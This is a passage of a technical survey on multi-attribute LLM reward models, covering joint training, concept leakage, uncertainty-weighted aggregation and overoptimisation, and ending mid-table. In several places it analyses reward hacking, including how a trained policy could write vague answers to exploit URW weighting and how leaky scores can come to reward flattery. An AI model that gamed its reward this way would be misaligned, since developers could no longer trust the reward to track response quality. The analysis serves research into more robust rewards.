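Neural versions replace the sampling with a sum of two losses. Zhang and colleagues, whose separately trained attribute model had made their combined reward worse, presented a joint design called SMORM at the ICLR conference in 2026. It has one trainable backbone $f_\theta$ with a preference head $w_S$ and a set of attribute heads $W_M$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w_S,\,W_M}\; -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top(f_\theta(x,y^+)-f_\theta(x,y^-))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|W_M^\top f_\theta(x,y) - z\big\|^2\Big]$$

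The preference head takes the features, not the attribute scores, as input, so preferences can affect the attribute heads only through the backbone. The ratings and the preference pairs can come from different responses.

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. One shows that the average attribute score is at least $c\,r_s - \varepsilon$, where $r_s$ is the preference head's reward and $c$ is a non-negative constant. They conclude that a high reward guarantees decent attributes, which is too strong. If the features are bounded, both scores are too, so the inequality always holds for a large enough $\varepsilon$. The proof treats the features as fixed, so it would also apply to two heads on a frozen backbone. The theorem is also about predicted attributes, which may be wrong.

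In the other, more useful theorem, each loss adds information about the shared parameters, which reduces their variance and hence the error of both heads. But the argument assumes that one setting of the backbone is right for both tasks, so that joint training adds no bias.

The measured gains are large. These are RewardBench averages with Mistral 7B as the backbone:

| Training data | Attribute heads, alone | Attribute heads, joint | Preference head, alone | Preference head, joint |
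|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings | 66.0 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback ratings | 76.3 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 79.8 |

Part of the improvement must come from the additional data, since the joint model learned from both datasets and each baseline from only one. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model controls for this by deriving the preference pairs from the ratings. The attribute heads still improved from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. All four scores are close to 50, the score expected from guessing, so this is weak evidence that the joint loss helps without additional data.

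An 8-billion-parameter version with a gating network matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 using 20,000 rated responses instead of about 585,000, but it also had a newer backbone and different preference data. Its gating network was fitted afterwards on attribute scores that were already fixed, so this joint design still ends with an ordinary second stage.

The results on unfamiliar data are mixed but mostly good. Zhang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 400,000 pairs from one dataset and tested its preference head on two others. On HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the preference head was 83.2% accurate, compared with 73.4% for a plain Bradley-Terry model. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, it was 73.4% accurate, compared with 71.2% for the plain model and 73.7% for a three-model ensemble.

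In the policy-training and best-of-$n$ tests described earlier, the trusted judge's score kept rising under the joint model. With the stronger Mistral backbone, the plain reward model showed no clear reward hacking either, although the joint model still gained more. Zhang and colleagues report that training against the joint reward improved all five HelpSteer attributes, while training against the plain reward improved only complexity and verbosity. But those scores came from the joint model's own attribute heads, so the comparison is partly circular.

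A more basic gap in the evaluation is that Zhang and colleagues don't check whether each attribute head agrees with held-out human ratings of its attribute. They instead measure how well the heads' average predicts preferences, so a head that had come to predict preferences rather than its attribute would score very well.

### Evidence from concept bottleneck models

Research on image classifiers has compared the training schemes more directly. A *concept bottleneck model* predicts named concepts from an image, such as wing colour, and then predicts a label, such as the species, from the concepts alone. This is the same structure as a two-stage reward model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways to train one:

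- **Independent:** the label predictor learns from true concepts but receives predicted ones in use.
- **Sequential:** the label predictor learns from the predictions of a finished concept predictor, as ArmoRM's aggregator does.
- **Joint:** both parts train at once on a weighted sum of their losses.

They tested all three on grading arthritis in knee x-rays, with 10 clinical concepts, and on identifying 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. Errors on the x-ray task are root mean square errors.

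| Training | Arthritis grade error | Species error | X-ray concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | – | – |

Joint training made no difference to the arthritis grades but reduced the species error by more than four percentage points. Radiologists use the x-ray concepts directly to assign the grade, so changing them could do little to improve the grading. Koh and colleagues also weighted the loss for each bird concept at only a hundredth of the species loss, which left the concepts much freer to change than in the x-ray model.

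Concept accuracy barely fell, but the bird data make this result look better than it is. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels by majority vote. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) criticises this step for introducing artifacts. A crow's wings are labelled black even in a photograph that hides them, so a model can score well on "black wings" by recognising crows.

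The advantage of joint training also depends on small design choices. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used a different image network and found bird classification accuracy of 77.5% with independent training and 75.4% with sequential training. Joint training reached 78.8% without a sigmoid between the two parts and 75.4% with one, and both joint versions had lower concept accuracy than independent or sequential training. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) describes a tradeoff in which joint training gives better task accuracy and sequential training gives more robust concepts.

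### When attribute scores stop meaning what their names say

A joint model can lower its preference loss by using the attribute scores to store anything that predicts preference, even if it doesn't match the attribute's name. Researchers call this *leakage*. It matters for a reward model because developers rely on those names when they use the scores. If a "correctness" score partly measures flattery, a gating network that puts more weight on correctness for maths questions will also reward flattery more.

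Freezing the first stage reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that continuous concept scores carry extra information even when the concept predictor never sees the task. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a demonstration in which a model has to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only two concepts, such as "is a 4" and "is a 5". True yes-or-no answers identify only two of the ten digits, so they allow an accuracy of about 60%. But a network's score for "is a 4" tends to be a little higher for a 9 than for a 0, and a label predictor can exploit such differences. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that rounding each score to yes or no prevents this, provided the concept predictor was trained separately. Rounding would also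 discard most of the detail in a helpfulness score.

Several tests for leakage carry over to reward models:

**Compare information.** *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* checks whether a predicted concept has more mutual information with the label than the true concept does. Random error can only destroy information, so a helpfulness score that predicts preferences better than true helpfulness must contain something else. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures what the predicted scores $\hat c$ add once the hard concepts $c$ are known:

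$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c)$$

For a reward model, the developer can fit a model that predicts preferences from trusted ratings, then check whether adding the predicted scores improves the fit. The ratings must be accurate, because otherwise the predicted scores may improve the fit just by correcting noise in the ratings.

One test is to shuffle the ratings. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains the model after assigning each image another image's concept labels. If every prediction depends on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 50% for preference pairs.

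Another test in the same paper replaces predicted concepts with true ones and leaves the label predictor unchanged. Accuracy should stay the same or rise. If it falls, the label predictor was relying on something other than the concepts. The paper's model passed both tests, while an older design whose label predictor uses continuous concept scores leaked strongly.

Zhang and colleagues' results hint at what these tests might find in a reward model. They compared attribute scores for the better and worse response in RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style separately from content. On pairs with similar style, joint training raised the average gap in correctness from 0.00 to 0.43, as expected if the correctness head improved. The verbosity results are more worrying. When the better response was the detailed one, its verbosity score was on average 0.30 lower than the concise response's, and when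 the better response was the concise one, its score was 0.33 higher than the detailed response's. Unless the sign is reversed because verbosity counts as a penalty, joint training taught the head to give shorter answers higher verbosity scores.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting the label predictor to the named concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. This is a fair argument for allowing leakage in a classifier, but as with biased weights, the extra accuracy may be lost when a policy is trained against the reward.

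### How a wrong preference model damages a good first stage

Leakage also happens in the joint likelihood when the preference model omits something that annotators care about, even without a flexible neural network. Suppose the backbone has two independent features, correctness and flattery, each with variance 1. Ratings of correctness are unbiased, but annotators give flattery half as much weight as correctness in their preferences. The reward model has a single attribute, labelled "correctness".

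For a linear aggregator, the best joint fit depends on the ratio $\rho$ of the information in the preference data to the information in the ratings:

| $\rho$ | Correctness in the score | Flattery in the score | Weight on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen first stage) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.25 |

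The ratings alone would have produced a perfect correctness score. As preference data accumulate, the joint fit mixes flattery into that score because the model has no separate term for it. In the last row, multiplying the score by its weight gives a reward of 1.0 for correctness and 0.5 for flattery, which matches the annotators exactly. With more preference data, the reward predicts preferences better but measures its stated attribute less accurately, even as the standard errors shrink.

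One remedy is to give the reward an extra, unnamed term that covers whatever the attributes don't. SMORM's separate preference head does something similar, and it probably reduces distortion in the attribute heads. But an unrestricted extra term could also absorb the contribution of correctness, which would make the weight on correctness arbitrary. The developer therefore has to penalise the extra term so that it explains only what the attributes can't.

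### Cutting the feedback

The other remedy is to block the preference data from changing the attribute predictor. Bayesian statisticians call this *cutting feedback*. A full joint analysis and a cut one differ in one factor:

$$\text{full: } p(\Theta \mid \text{ratings, preferences})\; p(w \mid \Theta, \text{preferences})$$
$$\text{cut: } p(\Theta \mid \text{ratings})\; p(w \mid \Theta, \text{preferences})$$

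A cut is better than freezing the heads because it passes the uncertainty in $\Theta$ on to the weights, while freezing treats $\hat\Theta$ as exact. The parameter-draw bootstrap from the previous section does almost the same thing as a cut.

A developer should cut the feedback from preference labels to the parameters but not to the hidden attributes of individual responses. In the worked example, suppose the developer draws a plausible true helpfulness for each response from its score and length, ignores the preference label, and fits a linear aggregator to the draws. The weights come out at 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.2 for length, exactly as biased as before, because the draws contain fresh noise unrelated to the label. The developer should instead estimate $\Theta$ and the error variances from ratings, hold them fixed within each draw, and maximise the preference part of the likelihood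 over $w$ alone. The integral in that likelihood then accounts for the noise correctly.

In the flattery example, the cut model fails to explain a fifth of the variance in preferences that the features could have explained. Cutting protects the meaning of the score but not its weight. If flattery and correctness correlated at 0.5, the correctness score would still measure only correctness, but its weight would rise from 1 to 1.25 to account for some of the missing flattery. If the preference model is right, cutting also discards information that could have improved the heads with few ratings.

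To choose between the two, a developer can train the heads both ways and compare them on trusted attribute ratings that neither version was trained on. If joint training brings the correctness head closer to the human correctness ratings, including on pairs where the better-liked answer is less correct, the feedback is helping. If preference accuracy rises while agreement with the ratings falls, the feedback should be cut. The choice can differ between heads. Preferences can add little to a head trained on 240,000 ratings, but they might greatly improve one trained on 13,000, which is also the easiest to corrupt.

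## Giving less weight to unreliable attribute scores

The methods described so far give an attribute the same weight regardless of how accurately the predictor can score it for a particular response. But a predictor may score an answer's formatting reliably and its correctness unreliably. Several recent methods estimate the reliability of scores and pass the estimates to the aggregator, usually so that less reliable scores count for less. This makes sense when several scores measure the same thing, but when they measure different things, it also changes what the model rewards.

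### A distribution for each attribute

The uncertainty-aware reward model (URM) by Lou and colleagues, whose ensemble version came up earlier, replaces each attribute score with a normal distribution. Head $j$ outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$, and the maximum-likelihood version is trained to maximize the probability of the ratings under these distributions. A large $s_j$ means ratings of similar responses vary a lot. URM models the attributes as independent.

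In the second stage, URM combines the attribute scores using preset weights or a gating network, which Lou and colleagues train on preference pairs while the heads stay frozen. The standard deviations don't affect the weights. Removing the gating network lowers the average RewardBench score only from 92.9 to 92.6, and even that difference may be due to overlap between the network's training pairs and the benchmark.

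Lou and colleagues instead use the standard deviations to decide which rewards to trust, and they discard or penalise responses with a high total variance $\sum_j s_j^2$. This total ignores the weights. For independent scores, the variance of the reward is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sum_j w_j^2 s_j^2$$

Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and verbosity a weight of 0.1. One response has a variance of 0.1 for correctness and 0.9 for verbosity, and another has the reverse. The two variances add up to 1.0 for each response, but the variance of the reward is 0.09 for the first and 0.73 for the second.

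The total still carries some information. Lou and colleagues found that the model was more accurate on 2,000 held-out prompts when they kept only low-variance rewards. They also found higher variance on unfamiliar inputs than on training data, but the unfamiliar inputs were three multiplication problems, such as 233 × 6124. A model could pass that test without being able to recognise a subtly unusual answer.

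### Weighting rules by the spread of their ratings

ENCORE does use a measure of reliability to set the weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rate the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs on ten safety rules, such as respect for privacy. They trained one head per rule and set the weights with a formula:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2$$

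$H_k$ is the entropy of rule $k$'s ratings across the whole dataset. It is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if every rating is equally common. Li and colleagues chose this measure because rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93.

This strong pattern also held with a smaller rating model. But Li and colleagues tested only safety rules, and there is no general reason for the pattern to hold. Entropy measures how much ratings vary between responses, not how uncertain each rating is. Suppose one rule perfectly detects a violation that half of all responses contain, and another flags 1% of responses at random. The perfect rule has an entropy of 0.69 and the useless one 0.06, so ENCORE gives the perfect rule only 73% as much weight as the useless one.

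Li and colleagues also prove a theorem about fitting the weights to preferences. They read it as showing that high-entropy rules get almost no weight, but the theorem defines a high-entropy rule as one that doesn't rate better responses higher than worse ones. A rule like that should get no weight whatever its entropy, and the perfect rule in the example doesn't fit the definition, so the theorem supports fitting the weights more than it supports using entropy.

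On RewardBench's safety tasks, ENCORE scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a gating network like ArmoRM's. ENCORE judged about 22 more of the 740 pairs correctly than equal weights did, and 17 of those 22 came from a single task. With another backbone, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%, but random weights scored 80.6%, so equal weights were a weak baseline there.

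### Experts with learned variances

*PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) passes uncertainty to the second stage more directly. It attaches eight *experts* to a frozen language model, and each expert outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for a response. The experts learn from preference pairs without attribute ratings, so Zhou and colleagues labelled them afterwards by checking which attributes each one predicted best. For example, one did well on humour and storytelling, and another on rigour and factual accuracy.

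In the first stage, expert $k$'s probability for a pair uses the same approximation as in earlier sections:

$$P_k \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_k(y^+)-\mu_k(y^-)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\big(\sigma_k(y^+)^2+\sigma_k(y^-)^2\big)}}\right)$$

If an expert keeps favouring the losing response on some kind of pair, it can reduce its loss by raising $\sigma_k$ for those pairs. The larger denominator also weakens their effect on the means. Zhou and colleagues keep $\sigma_k$ between 0.3 and 5, so the denominator scales the gradient by 0.97 at the lowest $\sigma_k$ and 0.22 at the highest. Weakening the effect of these pairs lets experts specialise instead of averaging over conflicting preferences.

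In the second stage the experts are frozen, and a *router* learns to turn the prompt into weights $\pi_k(x)$. It maximises

$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x) = \sum_{k}\sum_{l}\pi_k(x)\,\pi_l(x)\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_k(y^+)-\mu_l(y^-)}{\sqrt{\sigma_k(y^+)^2+\sigma_l(y^-)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An expert with a large $\sigma_k$ contributes probabilities close to 50%, so it has little influence on the prediction even if its weight is high.

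The terms with $k \ne l$ compare one expert's score for the winner with another expert's score for the loser, which is a problem because first-stage training depends only on differences between scores from the same expert. An expert could add 3 to its scores for every response to a prompt without changing its loss, but these cross terms would change a great deal. The router's weights may therefore partly reflect arbitrary offsets.

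Zhou and colleagues call $\sigma_k$ epistemic uncertainty, but it mostly reflects conflict among the training labels, which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty. Training on more pairs with the same conflicts wouldn't reduce it, and nothing in the loss makes it large on unfamiliar responses. But it was 25% higher on RewardBench than on HelpSteer2, which Zhou and colleagues treat as familiar data, so a high value is at least a weak sign that a response is unfamiliar.

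PRISM's average accuracy on HelpSteer2 was 79.1%, compared with 76.3% for a single-score model and 78.3% for MiCRo, an earlier mixture model with a router. On RPR, a dataset in which the preferred response depends on a stated criterion, PRISM scored 83.2%, the single-score model 65.9% and MiCRo 82.2%. Most of PRISM's gain over the single-score model on RPR must come from using the criterion, because MiCRo also uses it and scored only one point lower.

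### Agreement across paraphrased prompts

A judge accessed through an API may return only a yes or no for each criterion, without a confidence score. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* with a method called Uncertainty-aware Rubric Weighting (URW), which asks the judge about each criterion in six paraphrased ways. Let $\hat v_k$ be the share of "yes" answers for criterion $k$, and let $\tilde v_k$ be the majority vote, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

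URW compares each vote with about 2,000 *calibration* verdicts whose correct answers $v_i^*$ are known. The error of a calibration verdict is $s_i = |\hat v_i - v_i^*|$, which is 0 if all six prompts gave the right answer and 1 if all six gave the wrong one. The weight of a new verdict is

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_i \ge \min(\hat v_k,\,1-\hat v_k)\}}{N_{\text{cal}}+1}$$

This is a *conformal p-value*. If the majority is right, the new verdict's error is $\min(\hat v_k, 1-\hat v_k)$, and the weight is roughly the share of calibration verdicts with an error at least that large. The reward is then the weighted share of criteria met:

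$$R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \tilde v_k}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here is how the weights would look with a made-up calibration set of 1,999 verdicts:

| Vote | Majority right | Majority wrong | Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 1,400 | 99 | 93% | 1.00 |
| 5–1 | 200 | 60 | 77% | 0.30 |
| 4–2 | 100 | 60 | 63% | 0.20 |
| 3–3 | 80 ties | – | 50% | 0.15 |

The weight falls as disagreement grows, but it isn't the probability that the verdict is right. One dissenting answer cuts the weight by 70%, although the majority is still right 77% of the time. A unanimous vote always gets a weight of 1 because no calibration error is below zero, so it would get that weight even if half of all unanimous votes were wrong.

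#### What the theorem guarantees

Pan and colleagues prove that, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(\tilde w_k \le \alpha \;\text{ and the majority is right}\big) \le \alpha$$

For instance, at most 5% of verdicts can be both correct and weighted at 0.05 or less. The theorem requires the calibration verdicts and the new ones to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means they come from the same population. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can break this condition, because the policy's responses change during training.

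They also point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that wrong verdicts get a low weight. If a judge makes the same mistake with all six prompts, the mistake gets full weight. Giving every verdict a weight of 1 would also satisfy the theorem, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer URW to equal weights.

#### Results against equal weights

The case for URW therefore rests on experiments. These are its accuracies on preference pairs with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge:

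| Benchmark | Pairs | One prompt, equal weights | Six prompts, equal weights | URW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 1,147 | 78.0% | 77.9% | 80.2% |
| ResearchQA | 169 | 63.3% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
| RM-Bench | 387 | 72.9% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 456 | 76.6% | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 480 | 62.5% | 68.2% | 75.9% |

With the other two main judges, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM 5.3, URW also beat equal weights on every benchmark, by 1.5 to 8.3 percentage points. The middle column shows that majority voting alone explains only a small part of this improvement.

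Some of the rest probably comes from breaking ties. With a handful of yes-or-no criteria, two responses often meet the same number of them, and Pan and colleagues count a tie as half right. Almost any unequal weights would break most ties, and so would a plain average of the shares $\hat v_k$. That average isn't among the baselines, so it's unclear how much the conformal calibration adds.

The choice of criteria affected accuracy far more than the weights did. When Pan and colleagues replaced RubricBench's human-audited rubrics with ones written by a language model, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 50.1% with equal weights, and URW raised it only to 51.5%.

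The gains were much larger when Pan and colleagues trained policies against the reward. With Qwen 3 8B as the policy, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, rose from 61.9% with equal weights to 76.5% with URW. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 55.1% to 65.7%. A GLM 4 policy improved even more. They don't report the spread across training runs for these results, so some of the difference could be luck.

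A policy could also exploit the formula by writing vague responses. Suppose a response clearly meets four criteria and clearly fails a fifth, so its reward is 0.80. If the response is instead vague enough that one of the six prompts gives a passing result on the fifth criterion, the weight of that failure drops to 0.30, as in the example above, and the reward rises to $4/4.3 = 0.93$. A plain average of the shares would rise only to 0.83. Training could therefore teach the policy to be vague about whatever it can't do, although the reported results don't show whether this happens.

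### Confidence and disagreement between judges

RaRE, by Liu and colleagues, is a better fit for reliability weighting because its judges all measure the same quantity. Two judges each read the whole rubric and rate the response from 1 to 5. RaRE reads the probability that judge $j$ assigned to each rating and computes the expected rating $E_j$ and the variance $V_j$. The more confident judge then counts for more:

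$$R = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

RaRE also drops responses on which the judges disagree strongly. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the two ratings of a response differ by more than a threshold (1.2 points in the medical experiments), RaRE replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the responses it kept, so the policy learns nothing from the dropped response.

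Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on medical questions and tested it on the English part of HealthBench, a rubric-graded benchmark of health conversations:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek and Gemini, plain average | 0.307 |
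| DeepSeek and Gemini, plain average, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, dropping disagreements | 0.364 |

The full method, which combines confidence weighting with dropping disagreements, scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. Neither technique helped without the other. With the stronger pair of judges, confidence weighting alone scored slightly below both judges, and dropping disagreements while averaging whole-number ratings scored lower still, at 0.295. Plain averaging scored 0.307, but with a different, weaker pair, so its gap from 0.364 is weak evidence about the effect of confidence weighting.

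RaRE still came first when GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the same responses, scoring 0.355 against 0.332 for the best single-judge policy. So the fact that GPT-4o-mini had also graded the test doesn't explain RaRE's lead.

Variation between training runs is a more serious concern. For the DeepSeek and Gemini pair, on a subset of 1,000 test prompts, dropping about 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but a looser threshold that dropped only 2% lowered it to 0.273. Leaving out so few responses seems unlikely to lower the score that much unless scores vary a lot between training runs. The 95% interval for RaRE's best score, 0.353 to 0.374, comes from resampling test prompts and doesn't include that variation, so it is too narrow for the same reason as a bootstrap that never refits the first stage. On GPQA Diamond, where Liu and colleagues did train each method five times, RaRE scored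 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

#### When confidence is misleading

Inverse-variance weighting also assumes that each judge's errors average zero, but the judges here differ in leniency. In four further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, Liu and colleagues dropped about a quarter of 25,600 responses. GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.61% of the dropped responses higher than DeepSeek had. The rubric for one of them required the response to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should stand, but the response argued the opposite. DeepSeek gave it 1.96 out of 5, while GPT-4o-mini's expected rating was 4.99, which is only possible if GPT-4o-mini was almost certain.

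With equal weights, a constant difference in leniency between judges does no harm, because it adds the same amount to every response's reward, but with confidence weighting it can distort the comparison between responses. Suppose two responses are equally good, and the lenient judge gives both a 4 while the strict judge gives both a 3. The plain average is 3.5 for both. If the lenient judge has a variance of 0 on the first response and 1 on the second, and the strict judge has a variance of 1 on the first and 0 on the second, the weighted ratings are 3.67 and 3.33. The policy would learn to prefer the first response even though the two are equally good.

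A one-point difference is also too small for RaRE to drop. This might partly explain why confidence weighting did poorly on its own. Subtracting each judge's average rating for the prompt before combining the ratings would solve the problem.

Dropping the response avoids a false reward in the bone-marrow case, but then the policy isn't penalised for a violation that one judge caught. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could remove cases where only one judge notices a safety problem.

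### One quantity or several

If several judges give independent, unbiased readings of the same quantity, their weighted average estimates that quantity for any weights that sum to one. Weights proportional to $1/s_j^2$, where $s_j^2$ is judge $j$'s error variance, make the average as precise as possible. But attribute scores measure different quantities, and their weights determine what the reward measures, so a developer can't adjust the weights for precision without changing the target.

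Suppose people value correctness at 0.8 and politeness at 0.2. The two attributes are independent and both have variance 1, but correctness is much harder to judge.

| | Correctness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Error variance of the score | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| True weight divided by error variance, rescaled | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| True weight times reliability, rescaled | 0.69 | 0.31 |

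Suppose a correct but blunt answer scores 1 for correctness and 0 for politeness, while a polite but wrong one scores 0 and 1. The correct answer wins by 0.8 to 0.2 under the true weights but loses by 0.29 to 0.71 under inverse-variance weights, even though the scores happen to be exactly right.

The last row shows the correct adjustment for noise, which multiplies each true weight by the score's reliability. This gives the best linear prediction of the true reward, and correctness still counts for more than twice as much as politeness. As the section on bias showed, fitting an aggregator to preferences already produces these weights. Discounting the fitted weights for reliability would count the noise twice and bring them to 0.55 and 0.45.

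When reliability varies between responses, the aggregator should keep the attribute's weight and replace an unreliable score with a better estimate. If the judge's correctness score for an answer is unreliable, a reasonable estimate is the average correctness of similar answers. Removing the attribute from a weighted average is equivalent to filling in the missing score with the response's own average on the other attributes, so a fluent, well-formatted answer gets credit as if it were also correct. URW gets closer to this result as an attribute's weight shrinks.

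This matters because the doubtful criteria are often the important ones. Pan and colleagues observe that format checks are usually clear-cut, while tone, helpfulness and content quality are harder to judge. In their motivating example, an anxious user asks for help with an interview, and people prefer the kind answer to the curt one. The judge wrongly credits the curt answer with an empathetic tone, so it wins by four criteria to three. Without the tone criterion, the answers tie at three each, so if the other verdicts are equally certain, lowering the weight on tone can't make the kind answer win. The judge has to get the tone right, and asking it six times may help with that.

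Fan and colleagues provide the best evidence for weighting criteria by reliability, at least to some extent. A judge's gain on a criterion is the score gap described earlier, and with equal weights, criteria with larger gains already count for more. When Fan and colleagues used true labels to give every criterion the same gain, the share of response groups that Mistral-7B ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's score. Weights that a small network learned from labelled rankings improved the results in nine of ten settings, while the benchmark's official importance weights helped in only four.

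However, Fan and colleagues define the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, so every criterion counts equally. Giving more weight to the criteria that the judge scores reliably can then improve accuracy with little downside. Some criteria matter more under the official weights, but this test counts them all equally, so a method gets no credit for respecting those differences.

### Does the final reward come with an uncertainty?

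Most of these methods use information about uncertainty to compute a different score, and then discard it.

| Method | Role of uncertainty | Uncertainty of the final reward |
|---|---|---|
| URM | Filters or penalises responses | Yes, but it ignores the attribute weights |
| URM ensemble | Filters or penalises responses | Yes, the largest gap between three models' rewards |
| ENCORE | Sets one fixed weight per rule | No |
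| PRISM | Affects expert training, routing and some rewards | A full distribution, but training reduces it to one number |
| URW | Sets a weight for each verdict | No |
| RaRE | Weights judges and drops responses | No, only a decision to keep or drop |

When all the verdicts are positive, URW loses all information about how the votes were split. A response that passes every criterion by four votes to two gets a reward of 1, the same as a response that passes them all unanimously.

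PRISM's distribution is the richest of these outputs, but its width reflects both uncertainty in the experts' scores and conflict between preferences. Suppose two experts have equal weights and standard deviations of 0.3, and one scores a response at 1 while the other scores it at −1. As a mixture, the reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.04. If the reward is instead the weighted sum of the two scores, and their errors are independent, the standard deviation is 0.21. The mixture's extra width comes from the conflict between preferences and would remain even if both scores were exact.

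Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning still reduces the distribution to one number. Their main training reward compares a response with a baseline answer and divides each expert's squared difference by its variance, which is inverse-variance weighting across different qualities. As printed, the formula would reward a response equally for being much better or much worse than the baseline. The policies improved, so the version they trained with presumably keeps the sign of the difference.

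With this reward, three policies scored 3.75, 6.55 and 20.2 on a newer version of Arena-Hard, compared with 3.05, 6.15 and 19.2 with a weighted sum of the experts' means. Zhou and colleagues credit the variances for the difference, but the baseline answer could also explain it, since only the first reward uses one. When they kept the variances but removed the router, the scores were lower than with the weighted sum.

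None of the single-model methods accounts for uncertainty in the weights. URM's standard deviations don't measure it, because they describe variation in the ratings rather than the effects of limited data. To compute an interval around the reward, a developer still needs the delta method or a bootstrap that refits both stages.

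## What happens when a policy is optimised against an overconfident reward

A response can get a high reward because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Optimisation favours both kinds, so the responses it finds are overrated on average, even if the reward model's errors average out to zero over ordinary responses.

To study this, researchers distinguish the *proxy reward*, the learned reward they optimise, from the *gold reward*, a trusted measure they use only to judge the result. *Overoptimisation* means optimising the proxy past the point where the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall.

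### How selection turns error into overestimation

Suppose true scores are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy adds independent normal error, also with variance 1. A developer samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, and the proxy's standard deviation is $\sqrt 2$, so the selected response's proxy score averages about 2.5, but its true score averages only 1.25.

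The factor of one half is the proxy's reliability. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if true scores and errors are normal and independent with mean zero, a response with proxy score $\hat r$ has an expected true score of

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \hat r] = \hat r\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

where $u$ is the error. The true score therefore keeps rising with the proxy score, just more slowly. Stronger selection widens the gap between them, but it does no harm.

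If every proxy score were multiplied by one half, the gap would disappear. As the section on bias explained, an aggregator fitted to preferences already shrinks its weights in roughly this way, but it applies the same shrinkage to every response, so it can still overestimate some of them. Suppose the scores of half the responses are exact and those of the other half have an error variance of 2, so that the average error variance is still 1. A linear fit again halves every score. A raw score of 1 gets a reward of 0.5, while the expected true score is 0.70. A raw score of 4 gets a reward of 2.0, but the expected true score is only 1.36, because over 99% of the responses that score this high come from the noisy half. The reward is right on average but too high for the high-scoring responses that an optimised policy will favour.

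### When the true score falls

Rare, large errors can make stronger selection harmful. In this table's last column, the proxy is exact except that it overrates one response in a thousand by 10 points.

| Responses sampled | Proxy score, normal error | True score, normal error | True score, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
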